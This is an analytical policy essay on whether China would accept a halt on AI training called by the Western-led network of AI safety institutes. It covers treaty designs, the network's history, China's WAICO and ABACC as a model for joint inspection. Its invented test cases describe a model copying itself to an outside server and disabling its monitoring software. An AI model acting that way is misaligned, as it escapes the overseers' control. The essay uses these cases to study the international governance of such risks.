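# Would China accept a halt called by a Western-led network of AI safety institutes?

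## The proposed halt, the institutes that would call it, and China's absence

Under a proposed conditional AI safety treaty, governments would let companies keep training more capable AI models until an appointed body found the risk unacceptable, and would then make them stop. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, outlined the idea in late 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed it further the following March in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen, and some think it could lead to human extinction.

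Under the treaty, AI safety institutes would decide when training must stop. These are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Several governments already run them, and the Observatory would rely on institutes like these rather than build a new body. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union joined their institutes into an international network. The Observatory includes China's institute among those that would decide, and Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty can only be effective if both the United States and China join. But China has never been a member of the network. If the network made these decisions, Beijing would have to shut down a Chinese company's training run on the finding of a group that formed without it.

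### How the halt would work

The treaty is a less drastic alternative to the international agreement that campaign groups such as PauseAI want, which would pause the development of the most powerful models everywhere. Many people consider such a pause politically hopeless, because human-level AI may still be a long way off and today's models do a lot of good. The Observatory instead proposes agreeing on the halt in advance and using it only if the danger comes. Its proposal built on "if-then commitments", which are promises that take effect if tests find a specified dangerous ability in a model. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers had recommended such commitments earlier in 2024. The Observatory wants the treaty in place early because a single technical breakthrough might leave human-level AI only a few months of training away, which would be too little time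 to negotiate a treaty.

Under the 2024 outline, the countries that sign agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to loss of control. The Observatory would have the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decide how close is too close. It argues that the institutes know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them. It concedes that the decision will remain hard whoever makes it.

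The mechanism proposed in the 2025 paper starts with a threshold for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and authorities can track compute because the hardware comes through a concentrated supply chain. Crossing the threshold would only mark a model for closer scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues do not fix a number and would let the institutes set and revise it. The other treaty proposals they review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 and a Biden administration executive order used 10^26. The institutes' choice of threshold would determine whose laboratories come under inspection, so China would have a stake in their work well before anyone called a halt.

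Developers above the threshold must then submit to audits of the model, their information security and their risk management. Accredited private firms could do the last two, but Scholefield and colleagues require a public evaluator for the model audit. That audit combines tests for dangerous abilities with red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An institute or another public body would test the model during training, at intervals the institutes approve, and with some access to its inner workings. The fullest access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. These are a company's most valuable secret, and a foreign evaluator might never get to see them, which is one reason Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to need to recognise one another's results.

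Under the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. If they formally find that a model or training run does pose such a risk, the states in the treaty must ensure that training stops and development pauses. The rest of the argument concerns this finding, called a halt determination.

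The paper's two sentences on this do not quite meet. If the institutes have to be convinced of safety, the burden of proof lies with the developer. If they have to determine that a risk exists, the burden lies with them, and a model they are merely unsure about falls in between. The 2024 outline came down on the developer's side. A laboratory would have to demonstrate that its model's risk of causing loss of control stayed below a figure such as 0.002% a year, which the Observatory gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. (The 2025 paper cites a different reactor figure, a US target for damage to the core of less than one in ten thousand a year, or 0.01%.)

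Testing can't yet produce such a number, which makes it harder to choose between these. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science, and they quote the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails at a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology falls far short of helping an amateur build a weapon. A decision to call a halt would therefore rest partly on judgement, and a government that distrusts the people making that judgement would have a real reason to object.

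After the finding, each state would enforce the pause at home, and no outside force would enter data centres to impose it. States would check on one another through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use, reports from companies that sell computing power, and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

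The paper's abstract gives an international network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations set no voting rule, an omission that matters a great deal to China. A halt might require a finding by one institute, by a majority, or by all of them. If the decision had to be unanimous, a Chinese institute could block any halt, but under majority rule it could be outvoted about a Chinese company.

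The proposals also differ in how much work has to stop. In the 2024 outline, signatories halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders, so a finding about one model could stop similar work in every signatory country. In the 2025 paper, states pause development only of the model that the institutes examined, so a country has to stop work only when its own model crosses the line.

The Observatory wrote in 2024 as if there were a Chinese body that would help decide on a halt. A few months later, Scholefield and colleagues wrote more carefully that China had no official national institute, and cited research identifying five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them.

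### The network that exists

China attended the first AI Safety Summit, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States launched the first two AI safety institutes there. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, despite some fierce opposition to inviting them, and China signed the closing declaration, which referred to an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI.

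The wording was narrower six months later at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement on cooperation in the science of AI safety. They declared their ambition to build a network "among key partners" (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). Chinese representatives attended the summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers, but China did not sign the statement. This did not by itself rule out joining the network, since Kenya had not signed either and became a founding member.

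The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as first chair. Scientists from governments outside the network also took part, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the American institute. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts from institutions doing similar safety work joined some of the sessions, though they had no formal standing as members.

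It is unclear why China stayed outside the network. DigiChina collected explanations that observers were offering in private: that Chinese bureaucracy had been slow to set up an institute, that the organisers wanted "like-minded" partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. If the organisers kept China out, an invitation might make a large difference, but if China chose to stay away, it would need some other reason to join. DigiChina itself judged that the lack of an institute at least partly explained China's absence. That explanation is now weaker, because China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the institutes in February 2025 and was still not a member of the network well over a year later.

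The network has changed its name and coordinator but not its members. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator, and listed the same ten members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul in summer 2026, also lists them.

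The network has no power to order a halt, and its members never set out to give it one. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a forum for technical expertise and described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand risks and "suggest solutions". The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, with each plan qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement contains no procedure for reaching a joint finding about a model and no duty to act on one. The members have run joint tests, but these were exercises in testing methods.

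Since the renaming, the network's published work has been about measurement methods. After San Diego the members listed eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) sets out. They agree, for example, that evaluators should state a test's purpose beforehand, publish enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. A decision to call a halt would need all of that. It would also need a risk model, a theory of how the ability a test measures could lead to harm in the world. The members' list of open questions includes whether evaluations should use risk models at all and how much evaluators should disclose.

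The network's first guidance document, finished around the time of the 2026 Seoul meeting, advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. The French institute's contribution is the most relevant to the treaty. It tells evaluators short of time and money to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. That is sensible advice for anyone designing a trigger for a halt, but neither of UK AISI's two accounts mentions such a trigger.

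The institutes also work within limits that their own governments set. The American member, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. Even the network's coordinator, UK AISI, depends on Washington's goodwill. In October 2026 the US government reversed a request that American developers not share their unreleased models with UK AISI, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If a close ally can lose access to American models at Washington's request, a Chinese evaluator should expect even less access.

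China and the United States have meanwhile begun talking directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. By 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing it as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries are setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expects them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be similar to the network's work, but it would include China and exclude the network's nine members other than the United States. The remarks Sputnik quotes do not commit either country to act on the other's findings.

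### What accepting a finding would mean

China could "accept" a halt determination in three ways. It might treat the finding as evidence, giving it some weight in its own assessment. It might recognise the finding as valid, agreeing that the model poses unacceptable risk. Or it might halt because of the finding. Only the third would meet the treaty's needs, though the first two could help bring it about.

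It also matters whose model the finding concerns. Take two invented cases. In one, institutes from the network test a model that a company in Shenzhen is still training. They report that it copied itself to an outside server and switched off the software monitoring it, and they issue a halt determination. In the other, they report the same behaviour in a model that a company in California is training. China's possible responses look like this:

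| | Finding on the Shenzhen model | Finding on the California model |
|---|---|---|
| China treats it as evidence | Chinese evaluators repeat the tests on the model and weigh both sets of results | Chinese evaluators run the same tests on Chinese models of similar ability |
| China recognises it as valid | Beijing agrees that the model is too dangerous but chooses its own remedy, such as tighter monitoring | Beijing agrees that the model is too dangerous and that Washington must stop it |
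| China halts because of it | Beijing orders the company to stop training | Under the 2024 outline, Beijing stops similar training in China; under the 2025 paper, China has nothing to stop |

In the California case, China might readily endorse a finding under the 2025 version, since it would hold back a competitor. Under the 2024 version, the same finding would require China to stop its own most advanced training runs because of tests on a model that its evaluators may never have examined. In the Shenzhen case, the finding would hold China back under either version, and the evaluators would need access that only China can grant. A general agreement to accept findings could obscure this large difference between the two cases.

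A government can also act without publicly accepting anything. Beijing might denounce the finding on the Shenzhen model as interference, have its own experts investigate, and quietly tell the company to stop. Outsiders would see the refusal, but they would see the halt only if they could see into the data centre. Even then, they could hardly know whether the finding caused the halt, because that depends on what the Chinese experts would have done without it.

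There are four broad answers to how China would respond. The first is that China will refuse any finding made without it, however good the science. The second, more hopeful, is that China objects mainly to being excluded and would accept findings if it had a seat, especially under joint staffing, where experts from both sides carry out one assessment and sign one finding. The third is that each side should make its own finding and rely on mutual recognition, an agreement to treat each other's test results as equivalent under set conditions. The bleakest is that neither China nor the United States will let the other's findings bind it, whatever the arrangement.

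## The view that China will refuse findings made without it

On this view, Beijing would refuse a halt determination from the network's institutes even if the tests behind it were excellent. One reason is that Chinese officials hold, as a matter of principle, that a small group of states has no right to make rules for everyone else. The other is a suspicion that a halt might keep China behind the United States in AI. It helps to take these separately because a better procedure might satisfy the principle without easing the suspicion. No institute has ever issued a halt determination, so the evidence comes from what Chinese leaders say about AI governance in general and from how their diplomats behaved when Americans raised the subject.

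### The objection in principle

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and it remains the basic statement of Chinese policy. In the text, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission on science and technology, the government asks all countries to pursue security that is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable", to give development and security equal weight, and to agree through dialogue on open, fair and effective ways of governing AI. In Chinese diplomatic usage, "common" security means that no state should protect itself at another's expense. Chinese officials also oppose exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and they could easily see the network, which formed without China, as one.

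Xi returned to the theme in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. An article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, reports that he said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo effort, and that he criticised restrictions on exporting advanced chips. *Waico*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, adds that he warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, apparently as a rebuke to American policy. These remarks concern trade, but they would also apply to a halt, because an official who already thinks that Washington uses "security" as a pretext for withholding chips will probably wonder whether "safety" is a pretext for stopping training.

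The conference's Chinese hosts stated the principle most fully in their Chair's Statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). They asked governments to practise "true multilateralism", give the United Nations the central role in governing AI, and ensure "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". A chair's statement doesn't need other governments' agreement and binds nobody, but it is good evidence of what the host wants.

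This objection is stronger because Beijing is not alone in making it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from KBC, the Kenyan public broadcaster. He was not talking about halts, but a government that refused to obey the network could quote him, and many countries outside the network would probably sympathise.

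The United Nations can't call a halt either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two UN bodies that might come closest. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, but the General Assembly has given it a mandate for only one more session. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every UN region and published its first report that summer. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. A Chinese official who insisted on the UN channel, even sincerely, would be referring the question to bodies that can't currently answer it, and the training run would continue.

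The principle is also narrower than a flat refusal. Chinese officials object to who decides, not to restraint itself. In the Chair's Statement they say that AI must always remain under human control, and that the world's leading AI companies "should advance R&D with prudence" and put guardrails on their models. Since the most advanced companies are American, this is mostly a request that others slow down, which fits the earlier suggestion that Beijing might happily endorse a finding against a model in California. The principle would also allow Chinese evaluators to use the network's results as evidence. It counts against recognising a finding as valid, and most of all against halting because of it.

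### China's own organisation

China began building its own body while the network was taking shape without it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where his government also published an action plan for global AI governance. He presented it as part of an effort towards what China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) calls "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance.

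On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and five others signed at the end of the month, according to Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and China was the first of them to approve the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

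No member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, signed in July, and neither did any EU state, according to The Business Times. So the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, all founders of the network, are outside WAICO, and China is outside the network. But some governments evidently don't see membership as a choice between Beijing and Washington. Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before the signing.

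WAICO would be directly relevant to a halt if it tested models or could order companies to stop. The published descriptions of its work point the other way. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua report, list three priorities:

- helping countries build up their own AI capacity, through training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries benefit equally
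- matching countries that have AI resources with countries that need them, and encouraging open-source development
- supporting the United Nations and a fair system of global AI governance.

They describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and say that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a member's AI development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional association of communications authorities in the former Soviet states, gives a more technical list of functions: harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. It also includes safe and trustworthy AI among the aims. Neither description mentions testing frontier models or stopping anyone's training, and an organisation that promises its members no unnecessary constraints would be a poor starting point for either.

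Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's Council of member states will decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories complete their membership, 26 of them could hold a meeting, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision that China opposed.

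So Beijing doesn't insist on a veto everywhere, which counts against the view that China would never submit to an international majority. But this is weak evidence that it would accept a halt. In WAICO, China would risk losing a vote on technical standards or training programmes, in an organisation that it proposed and hosts. Losing a vote on whether a company in Shenzhen must stop training its best model would be much harder to accept.

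Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. WAICO has no role in halts, so it isn't an alternative to the network in that respect. It matters politically for the refusal view because it gives Beijing a forum in which to tell dozens of governments that rich countries want to stop AI just as poorer ones begin to gain from it. Many might agree. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

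### The Geneva talks of 2024

Chinese officials' public statements may not reveal what drives them, and a private meeting in Switzerland in 2024 gives some evidence of the suspicion behind the principle. A large American delegation had gone there for talks with China on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the meeting two years later from the accounts of four people who attended. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

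Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally" see any American diplomatic initiative to limit or restrict a capability as a trap. If he is right, this suspicion is enough to support the refusal view without any legal principle, because a halt would restrict a capability and an institute in Washington or London would be asking for it.

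This is an American version of events. The former officials who discuss the talks under their own names, Sullivan and Daniel Remler, both served under Biden. Remler led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the meeting. A Chinese delegate might say that export controls were the right topic, because the Americans were asking China to help manage the risks of the most advanced AI while denying it the chips to build any. The delegate might see changing the subject to chips less as evasion than as a way of asking whether the Americans were negotiating in good faith.

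Sullivan and Remler disagree about why the Chinese side dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. Sullivan thinks the doubts were sincere. He says Chinese leaders were, and still are, less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, is the goal that matters. In his account, they concentrated on using AI in factories and services and regarded talk of extreme risk as abstract. Remler doubts Chinese claims to have no interest in AGI and no knowledge of its dangers. He thinks China trails because its laboratories lack computing power, not because its government chose a different goal.

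Both explanations predict a refusal in 2024, but they have different implications for the future. If Chinese officials really thought the danger was theoretical, convincing evidence could change their minds, even if it came from abroad. If they were bargaining from a weaker position, better evidence would have little effect, and the terms of the deal would matter more. The two governments' agreement in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons doesn't settle the question. It shows that Beijing can accept a limit that Washington also wants, but that limit applied equally to both countries, and neither needed an outsider's finding to put it into effect.

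### Whether a halt would freeze the ranking

The strategic case for refusal doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Take an invented example. An American company is four months ahead of its Chinese rival, which means that the Chinese company's best model today is about as capable as the American company's was four months ago. The American company's newest model reaches a danger line, and the institutes issue a halt determination. Suppose that the halt lasts a year and that any company still training keeps its present pace. These are the possible positions at the end of the year, with the lead measured in months of progress:

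| What the two companies do | Who leads after a year | Who has trained past the line |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt at once | American company, by 4 months | Neither |
| The American company halts, the Chinese one trains on | Chinese company, by 8 months | The Chinese company |
| Both train on | American company, by 4 months | Both |
| The Chinese company halts, the American one trains on | American company, by 16 months | The American company |
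| Each halts when its own model reaches the line | Nobody | Neither |

If Beijing expects the Americans to stop regardless of what China does, the table makes refusal look very attractive, because the Chinese company would turn a four-month deficit into an eight-month lead by continuing to train. If Beijing suspects that the Americans will cheat, refusal also looks wise, since halting alone would leave China sixteen months behind. Either way, China does better in the race by continuing. The same arms-race logic applies to the United States.

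Stopping a training run doesn't erase the model's weights. Unless the treaty requires the American company to delete or lock away the model that triggered the finding, the company still has a system more capable than anything in China, and perhaps it can keep using that system privately for research or lend it to its government. The Chinese company would have stopped with a model four months behind. That gap could matter a great deal if the stronger model can find weaknesses in foreign computer networks or speed up the design of its successor.

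The leading developer may also find it easier to get the halt lifted. If a developer has to convince the institutes that its model is safe, it helps to have the dangerous model to study. The American company could spend the year running experiments on it, while the Chinese company could only study a weaker one that might not show the problem. And if the network also decides when training may resume, China would depend on the judgement of outsiders for both the start and the end of the halt.

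These arguments are good but weaker than they first seem, because the second row of the table, in which only China trains on, is not a realistic option. If China trained past the line in public view, Washington would hardly keep its own companies idle for a year, so China's refusal would most likely lead to the third row, in which both train on. The American lead is four months whether both train on or both halt, but if both train on, both companies go past the point at which the institutes expect people to lose control. At a constant pace, then, a halt that both sides observe leaves China no further behind and removes a danger.

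A halt would keep China behind the American leader, but it would also stop the gap from widening. Suppose the leader uses its new model to do AI research and progresses 50% faster than before, while the Chinese company keeps its old pace. After a year of unrestricted training, the American lead would grow from four months to ten, which a halt would prevent. Now suppose instead that the Chinese company is catching up, making four months of progress for every three the leader makes. It would draw level after a year, but a halt would keep it behind. The strength of the strategic argument therefore depends on which of these Beijing expects.

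The evidence leans towards the first, though not heavily. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch their American competitors. But the newspaper also reports that Chinese progress has exceeded American expectations, especially since DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025. Some of that progress may come from copying. In 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving this. A country that catches up by copying has less to lose from a halt than one that catches up on its own, because it would soon have nothing new to copy once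 the leader stopped.

It also matters which treaty China would be refusing. The wider halt in the Observatory's 2024 outline would leave China four months behind, as in the first row. Under the narrower 2025 version, the Chinese company could lawfully train for four more months, until its own model reached the line. It would end up level with the American company, as in the last row, so the American company would have grounds to complain about losing its lead. China would still have to trust the institutes to draw the line in the same place for both companies, so its objection in principle would remain.

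Finally, Beijing might stop a dangerous model in its own interest, whoever gave the warning. A government that wants AI under human control, and cares a good deal about controlling what happens on its networks, would have reason to shut down the hypothetical Shenzhen model even while publicly rejecting the finding. That would protect people as well as accepting the finding would, if the company really stopped.

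There is a little evidence that China will take American warnings about AI seriously. In 2026, two years after Geneva, the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted it. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel on AI, and the two governments have since announced a wider dialogue. But people feared that someone else would use Mythos as a weapon, not that humans would lose control of it, and taking that danger seriously did not require China to stop training any models.

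## The view that China would accept findings if it had a seat

Chinese officials object mainly to who decides, so one answer is to let China help decide. Nobody has tried this with an AI model. The evidence comes from proposals, from a nuclear inspection agency that Argentina and Brazil have run together since 1991, and from two international reports on AI to which Chinese scientists contributed.

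Suppose three of the six experts who tested the invented Shenzhen model were Chinese. They helped choose the tests, so they can't easily complain that the tests were rigged. They saw the logs, so they don't have to take a rival's word for what happened. If they sign the finding, Beijing can still refuse to act, but it would have to explain why it doesn't believe its own scientists. It would also have heard the news first from people it knows, which may matter more than the embarrassment, because a minister in Beijing is more likely to believe a Tsinghua professor than a British civil servant.

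This argument is strongest for the first two kinds of acceptance, treating a finding as evidence and recognising it as valid. But the government decides whether to halt, and it can disown its experts by saying they exceeded their instructions or by replacing them.

### What kind of seat

Some Chinese accounts of the country's absence from the network support this view. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article by two scholars in China Daily, argued that China's distance from Western-centred efforts to set global rules did not mean it was indifferent to safety. A writer for Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, attended side events at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and reported that the Chinese delegation saw the network as an effort to standardise model testing within the West, which in practice would set rules without China. Some Chinese experts worried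 that their country would feel compelled to build a rival system.

None of them promised that China would obey a body it joined. Li and Li want China to be among the world's rule-makers, so they are demanding influence as well as complaining about procedure.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the network's first meeting, proposes three levels of membership, two of which could include China. Core members, which are countries with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, but have no vote. Observers, either institutions or individuals, would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate, or the network could admit Chinese institutions and scientists as observers. Possible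 observers include the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used platform for testing models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry that runs its own tests. The paper does not propose core membership for China because the United States and its allies might be reluctant to work so closely with it.

People who hold this view favour trying it out through projects with a fixed end date. If a joint project with a Chinese laboratory went badly, the difficulties would end with the project.

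Associate membership would bring Chinese scientists into the network but give them little part in deciding on a halt. An associate member could help design a test but could not vote on what the result meant. Adan and colleagues would also leave the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the network's scope, because they consider it more a matter of values than of evidence, yet anyone calling a halt would have to answer it. Status could be a problem too. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* suggests that, given China's ambition to lead in AI governance, it would not look good to follow a trend that Britain and the United States had started, and following as a junior member would presumably look worse.

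Full membership wouldn't solve this either, since China would have only one vote in eleven. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an international agency that would grow out of cooperation among allies, with only countries that met the agency's standards allowed to import the most advanced chips. Access to those chips would offer Beijing something its delegates in Geneva cared about. But China would be joining a finished system whose tests others had chosen, so it would lose the main benefit of a seat.

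The remaining option is a separate panel with equal numbers from each side. China's stated position leaves room for one. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements published by the American nonprofit MIRI, quotes the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as supporting discussions in the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI". Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 CAICT also launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) compared who carries out inspections under arms control agreements. They recommend that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later.

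### The Argentine and Brazilian inspectors

The best working example of equal staffing is the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentina and Brazil had long competed for influence in South America. In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in both countries sped up their nuclear programmes, and neither promised not to build a bomb. In 1991 they founded ABACC to check that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, calls it the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. In 2020 its experts carried out 114 inspections and made 70 other visits to verify facility designs.

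The two countries share control equally. A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians directs the agency, and ABACC states that this commission must tell both governments about any anomaly. An Argentine and a Brazilian share each technical department, and the governments split the budget of about $5 million a year. Marco Marzo, then one of the agency's Brazilian officers, described its inspectors in *ABACC*, a talk from the mid-1990s. The agency had about 70, half from each country, and they were not permanent staff. The governments put forward names, the commission approved a list, and the agency picked a team for each visit, trying to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who knew how that kind of plant worked.

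ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones to keep the results impartial. The inspectors work for this shared agency and follow rules that both countries wrote. This differs somewhat from joint staffing, in which a mixed team would test one AI model together.

Marzo's account of surprise inspections shows how far the officers trusted these rules. Brazil had an enrichment plant on a naval base. When Marzo's Argentine colleague planned to inspect it, he told Marzo only that a visit was likely in the next four weeks, and Marzo learned nothing more until it was over. Once the inspectors arrived, the operator could delay them for no more than two hours.

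Argentina and Brazil took over a decade to build this trust. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 and committed to purely peaceful uses in 1985. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant, and an Argentine delegation made the return visit a few months later. In January 1991 they swapped lists of their nuclear material and began inspecting each other, six months before signing the formal agreement. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the agency's directors, told Dunlap that confidence grew first among engineers and then spread to politicians. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* gives officials more of the credit because, although scientists designed the inspections, officials backed them and put them into law.

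Dunlap reports three conditions that made the agency, ABACC, possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. The United States and China fall well short on the second, and nobody knows whether they meet the third. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb, so each gave up something the other also lacked. A halt would require both the United States and China to pause while the United States was ahead. In the mid-1990s, ABACC covered 37 sites in Argentina and 30 in Brazil, so each country exposed about as much as the other, whereas the United States has about five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers.

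Finally, two honest teams could examine the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is, because inspectors can't measure that danger the way they weigh uranium.

Dunlap doubts that the system would work between rivals when only one has nuclear weapons, as with Israel and Iran. He is more open to it for India and Pakistan, which both have them. The United States and China fall between these cases, since both have strong models but one side is ahead. Hostility alone doesn't rule out technical cooperation. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear limits, including a Joint Verification Experiment that aided arms control agreements. Dunlap also notes that in the 1970s, Argentine and Brazilian officials would have thought an agency like ABACC illusory.

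### How a joint assessment might run

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They designed this to check that both countries were observing a slowdown, but the same access would also help inspectors judge whether a model is dangerous. They leave open who would appoint the inspectors, who would sign a finding and how to settle a dispute. ABACC suggests a way to appoint inspectors, but the other two questions need new solutions.

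As in ABACC, each government would nominate its experts, and a board with equal numbers from both sides would approve them. Washington could then keep out someone it suspected of spying, but either government could also keep out an evaluator for being too skilled. China's nominees might come through CnAISDA, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget.

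A compute threshold like the one in the Observatory's treaty would then determine which models were inspected. American companies would probably train most of the models above the threshold, so Chinese experts would spend much more time in California than American experts would in Shenzhen. The two governments could agree on equal numbers of inspections instead, but then some of the most powerful American models would go unexamined.

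The experts would work at the company. Choussat and Khoja would let them sit alongside employees, question them and enter data centres. The experts could read code, internal messages, experiment logs and records of computer use, but not change anything, and could use AI to search these records for signs of a violation. Choussat and Khoja accept that the experts would learn trade secrets, but argue that this would change little because states can already steal them. That argument is unlikely to reassure Western security officials. A more cautious version would have the mixed team run agreed tests on the company's own machines and leave with only the results. Marzo described a similar rule for ABACC, whose officers asked for secret information only when they needed it to reach a conclusion.

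It would help if the experts signed a protocol before testing, then a record of what the model did, and finally the conclusion. The protocol would set the tests and define a dangerous result. As a made-up example, they might agree that the risk is unacceptable if the model copies itself to an outside server in more than 2 of 100 trials. The first signature matters most, because at that point nobody knows whether the result will hurt a company in California or one in Shenzhen. If the Chinese government later rejected the conclusion, it would be rejecting a standard that its own experts had accepted when they might have needed it against the Americans.

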